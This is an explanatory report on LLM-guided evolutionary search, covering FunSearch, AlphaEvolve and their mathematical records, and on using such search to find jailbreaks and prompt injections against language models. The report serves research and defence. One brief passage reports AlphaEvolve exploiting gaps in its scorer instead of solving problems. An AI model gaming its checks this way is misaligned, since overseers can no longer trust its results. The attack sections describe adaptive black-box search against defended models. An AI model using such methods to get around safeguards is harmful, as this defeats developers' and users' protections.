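# LLM-guided evolutionary search for adversarial inputs to AI systems

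## What are evolutionary search and adversarial inputs?

LLM-guided evolutionary search is a method for improving texts or computer programs over many rounds. In each round, a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, writes altered versions of existing candidates. An automatic test scores them, and the LLM alters the better ones in the next round. The method became known through FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Researchers now also use it to search for adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make an AI system behave in a way its designers or users did not intend.

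Evolutionary search and adversarial inputs are both older than language models. Evolutionary algorithms go back to the 1960s. By 2004, researchers had shown that carefully altered spam could get past filters that learn from examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

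### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection to tackle problems with no known practical exact method. It maintains a population of candidate solutions, and a fitness function scores each one, with higher scores for better solutions. During selection, higher-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents and less likely to be removed. Mutation makes a new candidate by changing one parent slightly, and crossover, or recombination, combines parts of two or more parents. The algorithm scores the new candidates, replaces weaker members of the population with them, and repeats the cycle until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

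Evolutionary search can be used, for example, to find a short route for a delivery van that must visit thirty towns. Each candidate is an order in which to visit the towns, and shorter routes have higher fitness. Mutation swaps two towns in a route. Crossover copies a stretch of one route and adds the remaining towns in the order they appear in another. The search uses only the candidates' scores, so it works without any knowledge of why one route is shorter than another. These scores can come from a formula, a simulation or a chatbot's replies.

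This report uses fixed names for the components of a search over texts or programs. The mutator turns earlier candidates into new ones. Each new candidate is a proposal, and search effort is often measured by the number of proposals. The scorer tests a candidate and returns a number, a written comment or both. The archive stores the candidates from which the search picks later parents.

*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes classical mutation and crossover as operations that shuffle symbols without regard to their meaning. This does little harm to the van's route, because swapping any two towns gives another valid route. It does far more harm to code and prose. One wrong character usually stops a program from running, and even a 200-character program written with the 95 printable characters has 18,800 possible single-character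 substitutions and about 176 million double ones. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) treats character-by-character mutation of code as the naive approach, which makes the number of possible edits explode.

Researchers in genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves programs, traditionally coped by deciding in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use. This also limited what could evolve.

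### A language model as the mutator

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed a way around this. Public code repositories record the changes programmers make, each with a short note on its purpose. A model trained on these records can take a program and a note such as "small change to this function" and write a plausible edit. The team used such a model to mutate programs in an otherwise ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

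They tested the idea on a small function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. They then counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug, since all the corrections had to happen at once, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The language model, small even for its time at 300 million parameters, could still fix all five. Its success rate barely changed with more misnamed variables but fell with the wrong divisor, which was a different kind of mistake. General-purpose models given only instructions or a few examples did even better, so a mutator doesn't need special training on edits.

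Programmers correct misnamed variables every day, so the model had presumably seen many such fixes. The results of Lehman and colleagues' main experiment are harder to explain by familiarity. They asked the model for Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, a domain absent from its training data, and gave it one mediocre hand-made design to start from. They paired the model with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs.

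Classical mutation takes almost no compute, so a classical algorithm can run through millions of candidates. A language model makes better edits, but each call takes far more compute, and Brandenberger and colleagues note that modern systems often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates. Whether the better edits make up for the smaller number of candidates depends on how reliably each edit improves the candidate it starts from. The simplest mathematical model by Brandenberger and colleagues shows how much this reliability can matter.

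In this model, each candidate is a number, and its score is that number. Starting afresh means drawing a number from a standard normal distribution. Mutating a parent x gives μx plus random noise, and recombining two parents gives a weighted sum of them plus noise. The budget is n.

- If every operator shrinks what it inherits (for mutation, μ below 1), the best score grows only as the square root of 2 log n, times a constant. Drawing fresh numbers without any evolution achieves the same rate. Going from ten thousand draws to a million lifts that square root from about 4.3 to about 5.3.
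- If the best operator passes on the parent's value in full (μ equal to 1), the best score grows in proportion to n.
- If some operator amplifies the parent's value (μ above 1), growth is exponential.

The theorem assumes the upward push, so whether a particular language model supplies one on a particular task has to be tested. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) points out that methods of this kind can reach only text that the proposing model would itself write. Blind mutation doesn't have this limit, but it is hopelessly slow on text.

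### From altered images to jailbreaks and prompt injections

The best-known adversarial inputs are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a picture of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and an image classifier then labeled it a gibbon. The example has become a standard illustration, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

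Their recipe uses the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the classifier's error. The attack moves each pixel one tiny step that way:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, J its error and η the change to the image. The step size ε in the famous example was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Changes this small matter because they add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Researchers have also fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, one of several physical attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list.

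A language model's response has no single correct label, so misbehaviour takes forms other than misclassification. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two main forms by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user defeats the developer's intentions by getting the model to produce what the developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the endings of its detective novels, a reader who finds a wording that makes it name the murderer has jailbroken it.

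In a prompt injection, somebody else works against the user. The attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, in order to divert it from its task. A user might ask for a summary of a recipe, and a line planted in the recipe page might cause the assistant to print one fixed word instead. Researchers use harmless goals of just this type, because a program can check at once whether the word appeared. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) brought attacks through retrieved material to attention, with demonstrations on purpose-built applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the way language models take in text: instructions and data arrive through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. (NIST's vocabulary is wider here. It also recognises "direct" prompt injection,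 by the user, and reserves "indirect" for planted material.)

The two attacks constrain a search differently. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) observe in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a jailbreaking user doesn't need stealth, whereas a third party may face stricter limits on what the planted text can look like.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches for adversarial inputs depends on their access to the target model, the system whose failures they seek. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The other two levels are both black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. In the first, the attacker receives output scores along with the text, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.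 In the second, the attacker receives only the final text, like an ordinary user of a chat service.

White-box access is enough to attack image models. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, each of which yields a valid image. Text consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and no values exist between them. A gradient may point in some direction in the model's internal number space, but usually no token lies there. The attacker has to jump to an actual token, and the gradient is a poor guide to a jump that size because it describes only small changes. Attackers also have no direct formula for "make the response harmful", as they do for "make the classifier wrong", so they optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins with words of agreement.

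In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested existing white-box attacks by letting them alter up to 30 tokens of a prompt. When those tokens came after the question, the stronger of two attacks made GPT-2, a model without safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84% of cases. The same attack succeeded in 8% of cases against Vicuna, which had safety training. This lower rate was due more to weak search than to a robust model. The attacks also failed on test cases where the team knew from brute-force search that a working input existed, and altered images easily broke similar models that accept pictures.

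Gradient methods for text have improved since then but still take a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each for the standard method to tune a string of 20 tokens. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this kind of optimisation "extremely inefficient and close to random search". Ben-Tov and Sharif found slightly better results for gradient methods, which took the top places when they compared 14 optimisers on four open models using equal compute. However, a variant that replaced the gradient with random numbers roughly matched the standard gradient method. Gradients seem to help with text, but less than experience with images would suggest.

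Evolutionary search is attractive because it needs only a score, which can be computed from output text alone. The same procedure therefore runs against both an open model and a commercial service that hides its weights. It also edits whole phrases and keeps the text readable, whereas gradient methods tend to produce gibberish. Nasr and colleagues judge gradient attacks on language models still too unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. One of their methods is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations. Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison cannot confirm that advice because it left out language-model mutators and gave every optimiser the model's output scores.

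### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is the share of attack goals the attacker reaches, rather than the share of attacks that work, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. Whether a goal counts as reached often depends on a judge model, a language model that grades the target's responses.

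The number of tries can affect a measured success rate more than any other factor. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. In it, researchers reported 89% success for their own method on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for a gradient-based rival, but they kept the best of 392 responses per request for their own method and drew only one response per request for the rival.

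Both ways of counting can be valid. A jailbreaker can usually try again, so counting the best of many tries describes that threat fairly, while someone who plants one e-mail in an inbox may get only one chance. A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries, and two rates are comparable only if they are based on the same number.

Whether the attack suits the defence matters just as much. A static attack is a fixed text that testers reuse against every defence, typically taken from a public collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Research on image classifiers showed why this distinction matters, because variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had looked strong in their first evaluations. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against an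 attacker who adapts and has a lot of computing power, because a defence that a cluster of processors can overcome in a day is not secure.

An attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing how it works. The NIST taxonomy classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, on the assumption that the attacker knows which protections are in place. But an evolutionary search that scores its candidates on the defended system also adapts to the defence, because selection keeps the candidates that get through.

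## How does one round of search with a language model work?

AlphaEvolve applies the cycle of mutation, scoring and selection to computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind white paper, 2025). Its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, runs a simpler version of this cycle. Beyer announced in July that every Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve (*We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026).

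### What the user supplies

The user must write the scorer, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. If the goal is to find the largest network with some property, the scorer runs the candidate to get a network, checks that the network has the property and returns its size. For other tasks, the scorer may have to train a machine-learning model before returning a number.

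Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that users of the commercial version run this function wherever they like and send back only the scores.

The user also supplies a starting program. It must run, but it can be as simple as a one-line function that returns a constant. The language model may change only the blocks of code marked by special comments. A Google Cloud tutorial puts the scorer outside these blocks, so the model can't change it.

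A scorer can be unsound even if its code stays the same throughout the search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited gaps in the scorer instead of solving the problem. For example, a scorer can leave a gap by checking only selected points when a function should be positive everywhere.

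Finally, the user describes the problem in ordinary language for the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a first working set-up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts put in many months of effort. They spent those months discovering constraints that nobody had written down and finding scores that steered the search towards valid solutions.

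### From an old program to a new one

The cycle fits in a few lines of pseudocode, adapted here from Novikov and colleagues. The "child" is the changed program.

```
archive = [starting program and its scores]

while budget remains:
    parent, inspirations = sample(archive)
    prompt  = build_prompt(parent, inspirations, context)
    edit    = language_model(prompt)
    child   = apply(edit, parent)
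    results = test_in_stages(child)
    store(archive, child, results)

return best program in archive
```

Each round starts by selecting programs from the archive. AlphaEvolve selects one program as the parent, which the language model will edit, and several others as inspirations, which the model only reads. The selection has to favour good programs without picking the same few every time. Novikov and colleagues describe their selection method only in outline, as a combination inspired by MAP-Elites and island-based population models.

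FunSearch puts two earlier programs in the prompt without treating one as the parent and the other as an inspiration. It places the worse program first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and has the model write version 2. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) found that two programs worked better than one and that adding more helped little. They attribute the improvement to the model's ability to find a pattern across several programs and extend it.

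AlphaEvolve's prompts contain more. Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt starts with an instruction to act as an expert software developer. This is followed by an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the parent with 0.624, rules for formatting the edit, and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording of its prompts at random and have the language model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate archive.

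Adding one fact to the prompt can improve the result. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem about sets of points in a finite plane, where smaller sets are better. Mathematicians already knew how to construct sets that leave out about q^(3/2) of the plane's q² points, but AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q log q. The team then added the achievable size to the prompt, without explaining how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known size.

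The model answers the prompt with a short rationale and a list of edits. Each edit quotes a section of the parent exactly and gives its replacement. In the classifier example, one edit adds layers to the network and another switches to a training algorithm that discourages large weights. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to produce the child. This format lets the model change a few lines in a long file without copying the rest. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead.

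Novikov and colleagues divided this work between two of Google's Gemini models. The faster one produced most of the proposals, and the stronger one occasionally contributed better ones. The Google Cloud tutorial still uses such a mixture, weighted 70% toward a fast model and 30% toward a stronger one.

### Testing in stages

Some children don't run at all, and others are plainly worse than their parents, so giving every child the full set of tests would waste computing time. AlphaEvolve can instead arrange the tests by difficulty, which Novikov and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. It first runs each child on a small scale to expose faulty code, then tests it on harder cases in stages. A child advances only if its results in all earlier stages are good enough.

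Suppose a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and one child in twenty passes the quick test. Testing a thousand children then takes about 517 hours of computing instead of 10,000. However, the quick test may reject a program that does badly on easy cases but would have done well on hard ones.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* similarly recommends testing whether the program is correct before testing its performance, such as its speed or memory use.

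Systems differ in how they handle a child that fails. FunSearch discards it. In the Google Cloud tutorial, candidates pack 26 circles into a square, and a packing with overlapping circles scores minus infinity. The scorer also returns a written comment on what went wrong, which goes into later prompts. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends making such comments specific and gives "evaluation failed" as an example of a useless one.

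Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises graded penalties. A program that passes four of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none, but a pass-or-fail evaluation gives both the same score, so selection can't favour the better one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list a finely graded score as one of the conditions for FunSearch to work well. They consider theorem proving unsuitable because it is unclear how to score a partial proof.

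Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to capture in a formula. AlphaEvolve can have a separate language model grade these, then either add the grade to the program's other scores or reject programs whose grade is too low. It can also optimize for several scores at once, which Novikov and colleagues found often improves results even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs which excel in different ways give the model that writes new programs more varied material to work from.

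The round ends when AlphaEvolve stores the child with its scores and output, so that later rounds can use the child as a parent or an inspiration. AlphaEvolve runs many rounds at once.

Slow tests still limit how quickly improvements can build on each other. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. If each evaluation ran on one machine, ten successive improvements would take about six weeks. AlphaEvolve can shorten this by spreading each evaluation over many machines.

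### How AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the typical behaviour of the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function | a whole file, in any programming language |
| Length of the evolved code | 10 to 20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Context in the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, problem description, feedback from tests |
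| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
| Scores | one | several at once |
| Benefit from stronger models | none | yes |

FunSearch's design suits a language model that is weak but fast. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from Codey, a Google model for writing code, and chose speed over quality. Their results depended little on the choice of model. They thought the model made little use of information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. AlphaEvolve uses models that can make use of a problem description and test feedback. It needs far fewer samples, so each test can take much longer.

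The table doesn't show how much of the drop from millions of samples to thousands is due to the stronger models, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Georgiev and colleagues tested the choice of model more directly by running AlphaEvolve with a small model and with a much larger one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the small model needed about twice as many calls but was still by far the cheaper way to beat the best published result, costing a few dollars in total. On the harder problem of point sets in finite spaces, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

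In some experiments, runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that sometimes used cheap ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety. A stronger model for mutation is therefore worth its price mainly on hard problems.

Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* now recommends budgets that start at about 100 programs and rise to thousands for hard problems. If there is no clear trend in the scores after roughly 1,550 programs, it advises pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties.

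### Evolving an object, a builder or a searcher

Before the search starts, the user must decide what a candidate is. It can be the object the user wants, a program that builds the object, or a program that searches for it. Cap sets, a standard problem in combinatorics, show the difference.

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, where n is the dimension. Arithmetic is modulo 3, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to 0 in every coordinate, which happens when the three values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, with one card for each of the 81 points, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid "set". Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be in each dimension.

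If the candidate is the object itself, it is a list of points, and a mutation adds or removes some of them, as in classical evolutionary algorithms. A language model is a poor fit for such small changes because a conventional search can try thousands or even millions of times as many lists with the same compute.

If the candidate is a builder, the language model writes code that produces the list. This helps when good solutions have a pattern. One set of points that FunSearch found, for a problem related to cap sets, has more than 200,000 members, but a few lines of code generate it. Georgiev and colleagues give two further reasons for searching over programs. Many different programs can build the same optimal object, so the search has many ways to reach it. And the many mediocre objects on which a conventional search gets stuck may have no short program, which makes a search over programs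 less likely to reach them.

A builder can also work for every size of a problem. Georgiev and colleagues encouraged this by scoring each program on many sizes while showing the model good solutions only for small ones. They found that restricting the examples this way produced more general programs. Some of the resulting constructions were regular enough for mathematicians to study and extend.

If the candidate is a searcher, the language model writes a search algorithm, which has a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to find the best object it can. The algorithm's score is the quality of that object. One call to the language model starts a search through millions of objects, which makes up for the slowness of the call. Each searcher starts from the best object found so far. Selection tends to favour algorithms that explore broadly early in a run and ones that make fine adjustments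 later. The final object may therefore come from a chain of specialised algorithms, none of which could have found it alone.

Georgiev and colleagues got much better results from searchers than from asking for the construction directly, and they used searchers wherever they only wanted a good object. The drawback is that the evolved programs are hard to interpret. Novikov and colleagues hypothesize that builders suit highly symmetric problems and searchers suit the rest.

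For attacks on AI systems, the search can likewise target either an object, such as an adversarial prompt, or a searcher, which is an algorithm that looks for such prompts.

### A worked example: cap sets

For the cap set problem, FunSearch searches for a builder, a program that constructs the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the builder themselves and evolved only one function, `priority`, which gives every point a number. The fixed part of the program sorts the points by this number, highest first, and adds each one in turn to the set unless it would complete a line with two points already there.

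This algorithm is greedy because it never reverses a choice. The result contains no line, whatever numbers the language model's function returns, so a bad function can only make the set smaller. The algorithm can still produce a largest cap set, because it will do so if the function ranks that set's points above all others.

The search starts from a function that gives every point the same priority:

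```
def priority(point, n):
    return 0.0
```

With all priorities equal, the builder goes through the points in reverse numerical order. In dimension 3 it starts with (2,2,2), then takes (2,2,1), and rejects (2,2,0) because it would complete a line. It ends up with the 8 points that contain only 1s and 2s. Every other point lies on a line with two of these. For example, (2,0,1) lies on a line with (2,1,1) and (2,2,1). In dimension 4 the builder again keeps only the points made of 1s and 2s, of which there are 16. The largest possible cap sets have 9 points in dimension 3 and 20 in dimension 4.

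FunSearch combines the scores for different dimensions into one, for instance by taking their mean, which is 12 here. The three proposals below are invented, but their scores are the ones the builder would give them.

Proposal A reads the fifth coordinate of each point. Points in dimensions 3 and 4 have no fifth coordinate, so the program crashes and FunSearch drops it.

Proposal B returns the number of zeros in the point. The builder now picks points with many zeros first and ends up with those that contain only 0s and 2s. The set is different, but it still has 8 points in dimension 3 and 16 in dimension 4. FunSearch keeps the program because it ran correctly. It groups programs that have identical scores in every dimension and favours the shorter ones within a group, so Proposal B gains no advantage over the starting function.

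Proposal C ranks the points on a certain curved surface first:

```
def priority(point, n):
    on_surface = point[2] == (point[0]**2 + point[1]**2) % 3
    no_zeros_after = 0 not in point[3:]
    return 1.0 if on_surface and no_zeros_after else 0.0
```

In dimension 3, the surface has nine points, one for each choice of the first two coordinates. No three of them lie on a line. Three points on a line have the form p, p + d and p − d, and their third coordinates add up to 0 modulo 3. If all three were on the surface, that sum would also equal 2(d₀² + d₁²) modulo 3, where d₀ and d₁ are the first two coordinates of d. This is 0 only if d₀ and d₁ are both 0, which would make all three the same point. The builder therefore takes all nine points and reaches the maximum.

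In dimension 4, it takes each of the nine points twice, once with a 1 as the last coordinate and once with a 2. This gives 18 points, and adding any other point would complete a line.

| Candidate | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting function | 8 | 16 | 12 | in the archive |
| A: reads a fifth coordinate | crash | crash | none | dropped |
| B: counts zeros | 8 | 16 | 12 | kept, no advantage |
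| C: curved surface | 9 | 18 | 13.5 | kept and favoured |
| Largest possible | 9 | 20 | 14.5 | |

The starting function stays in the archive, but FunSearch will now choose it less often. The probability of choosing a group of programs with mean score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If T is 1, for example, proposal C is about 4.5 times (exp(1.5)) as likely to be drawn as the group containing the starting function and proposal B.

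A later prompt might show the starting function as version 0 and proposal C as version 1, with an instruction to write version 2. Only the result in dimension 4 can still improve. The score doesn't show which points a better set would contain, so the model has to guess from the code. Starting from the same constant function, FunSearch evolved functions that reach the maxima of 9 and 20.

### OpenEvolve, an open implementation

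Romera-Paredes and colleagues published code for FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve's code is closed. Researchers who want to inspect or change such a system often use *OpenEvolve*, an open implementation by Asankhaya Sharma (2025). It uses the same comments to mark the code that may change, and a scorer that returns a set of named measurements. Its sample configuration divides the archive into five islands.

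An open system also allows fairer comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another open system, ran OpenEvolve with matching settings and budgets and outperformed both it and a third open system on six of nine problems. For AlphaEvolve, it had to rely on Google DeepMind's published scores, so it could not match budgets in that comparison.

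## What has this kind of search discovered in mathematics and computing?

### Record-breaking constructions

FunSearch's best-known discovery is a large cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, in dimension 8. The largest previously known had 496 of the space's 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported one with 512. A program can check this result without relying on the language model. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one third point, so the program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that the third point is never in it.

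FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. In a high dimension n, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ points for some constant C. Earlier work had placed C between 2.2180 and 2.756, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2202.

FunSearch also evolved algorithms for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must be assigned to a container. The goal is to use as few containers as possible, and the evolved algorithms needed fewer than the standard ones.

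Novikov and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal. These percentages are for a hand-picked set of problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them.

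Some of the new records are:

| Problem | Better is | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere of equal size, in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | higher | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
| An autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 |
| Multiplications for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 6 matrix | lower | 93 | 90 |

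Most of the gains are small, and a construction usually gives a bound in only one direction. For example, the autocorrelation inequality concerns an unknown constant, and any function someone tries gives an upper bound on it. A simple formula gives π/2, about 1.571, which was once conjectured to be the best possible. AlphaEvolve's function lowers the bound to 1.5053. The best lower bound is only 1.28, and raising it requires an argument that covers every possible function.

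### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in machine learning and computer graphics. The textbook method for two 2 by 2 matrices multiplies 8 pairs of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 7 multiplications but more additions.

Strassen's method also works when the entries are matrices, so a program can multiply two large matrices by cutting each into four blocks, combining the blocks with Strassen's formulas, and doing each of the 7 block multiplications the same way. For 4 by 4 matrices, this takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For n by n matrices, the number grows as n^2.807, compared with n³ for the textbook method.

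AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. Used recursively on n by n matrices, it reduces the growth in multiplications to about n^2.792. The reduction is only 2% for a 4 by 4 matrix, but it compounds with each level of recursion. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which take six levels, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

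Each candidate in this search was itself a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that does this by following gradients, and AlphaEvolve improved it through 15 successive mutations. These changed, among other things, how the program measures its error and how much random noise it adds. The improved programs also set records for 13 other matrix sizes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that 54 sizes were tested and 38 results equaled the best known, which leaves two sizes where AlphaEvolve fell short.

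Methods with fewer than 48 multiplications existed long before, but they depend on the order of multiplication not mattering. They build on an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

One multiplication on the left yields two products that the answer needs, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. The two unwanted products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and subtract them wherever they occur. For 4 by 4 matrices, this takes 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman later reduced the number to 46 with a version that uses some divisions by 2, and Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, achieved 46 without the divisions.

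Expanding the left side gives b₂a₂, which equals a₂b₂ for numbers but generally not for matrices. The identity therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so these methods can't be used recursively as Strassen's can. Rosowski also found related formulas that allow recursion, but they need 58 multiplications for the 4 by 4 case. Novikov and colleagues mention the non-recursive methods in a footnote and compare AlphaEvolve only with recursive ones.

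AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices with 48 multiplications was probably not the first, even among recursive methods. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) point out in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Igor Kaporin published a similar result for complex numbers in November 2024. The AlphaEvolve white paper, published six months later, describes its own algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting after 56 years.

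AlphaEvolve's method and Kaporin's differ by more than a change of coordinates. Dumas and colleagues used such a change to turn AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational coefficients, which avoids the extra computation that complex arithmetic requires. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of coordinates can make the coefficients of Kaporin's method all real, let alone rational. They also proved that AlphaEvolve's method has no equivalent with only whole-number coefficients.

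The practical value is still small. The most efficient version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 7n^2.7925 operations, including additions. A 2017 version of Strassen's method by Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz takes about 5n^2.807, so the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with billions of rows. Much lower exponents are possible in theory. Moran and colleagues give the current best as 2.371339, but the methods behind such exponents save work only on astronomically large matrices.

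Mathematicians have kept working on the 4 by 4 case. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduces rounding errors. A database at the University of Lille lists 48 as the smallest known number of multiplications, and nobody knows whether 47 is possible. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that any shorter method must replace at least 13 of the 48 terms in one rational version of the current method, so small changes to that version won't be enough.

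### A test on 67 problems

The follow-up study by Georgiev and colleagues is a better guide to how often the search fails than a selected list of records, because it reports every problem the team tried, even briefly. It covers 67 problems, both solved and unsolved. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others.

The search worked best on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make such a set as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues worked in finite spaces, where each coordinate takes p values for some prime p. They scored each program on many large primes.

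In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement lies entirely in the small remainder.

AlphaEvolve had produced only a program that worked on the primes tested. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof that it always holds. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

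This chain of systems failed in four dimensions. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They noticed that the set differed from a published one only within a three-dimensional part of the space. The team hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, although the language model may have seen it in training.

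For the related problem of Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, but it was so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The mathematicians built on AlphaEvolve's idea, replacing the surfaces with simpler ones and adding a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better construction, which Tao wrote up in a separate paper.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was a specialist in the problem. It also did better when it worked on related problems together, such as packings of different sizes in different dimensions, because a program that does well on one is a good starting point for the others.

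Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. They value its breadth, since it can work through dozens of problems with little preparation for each.

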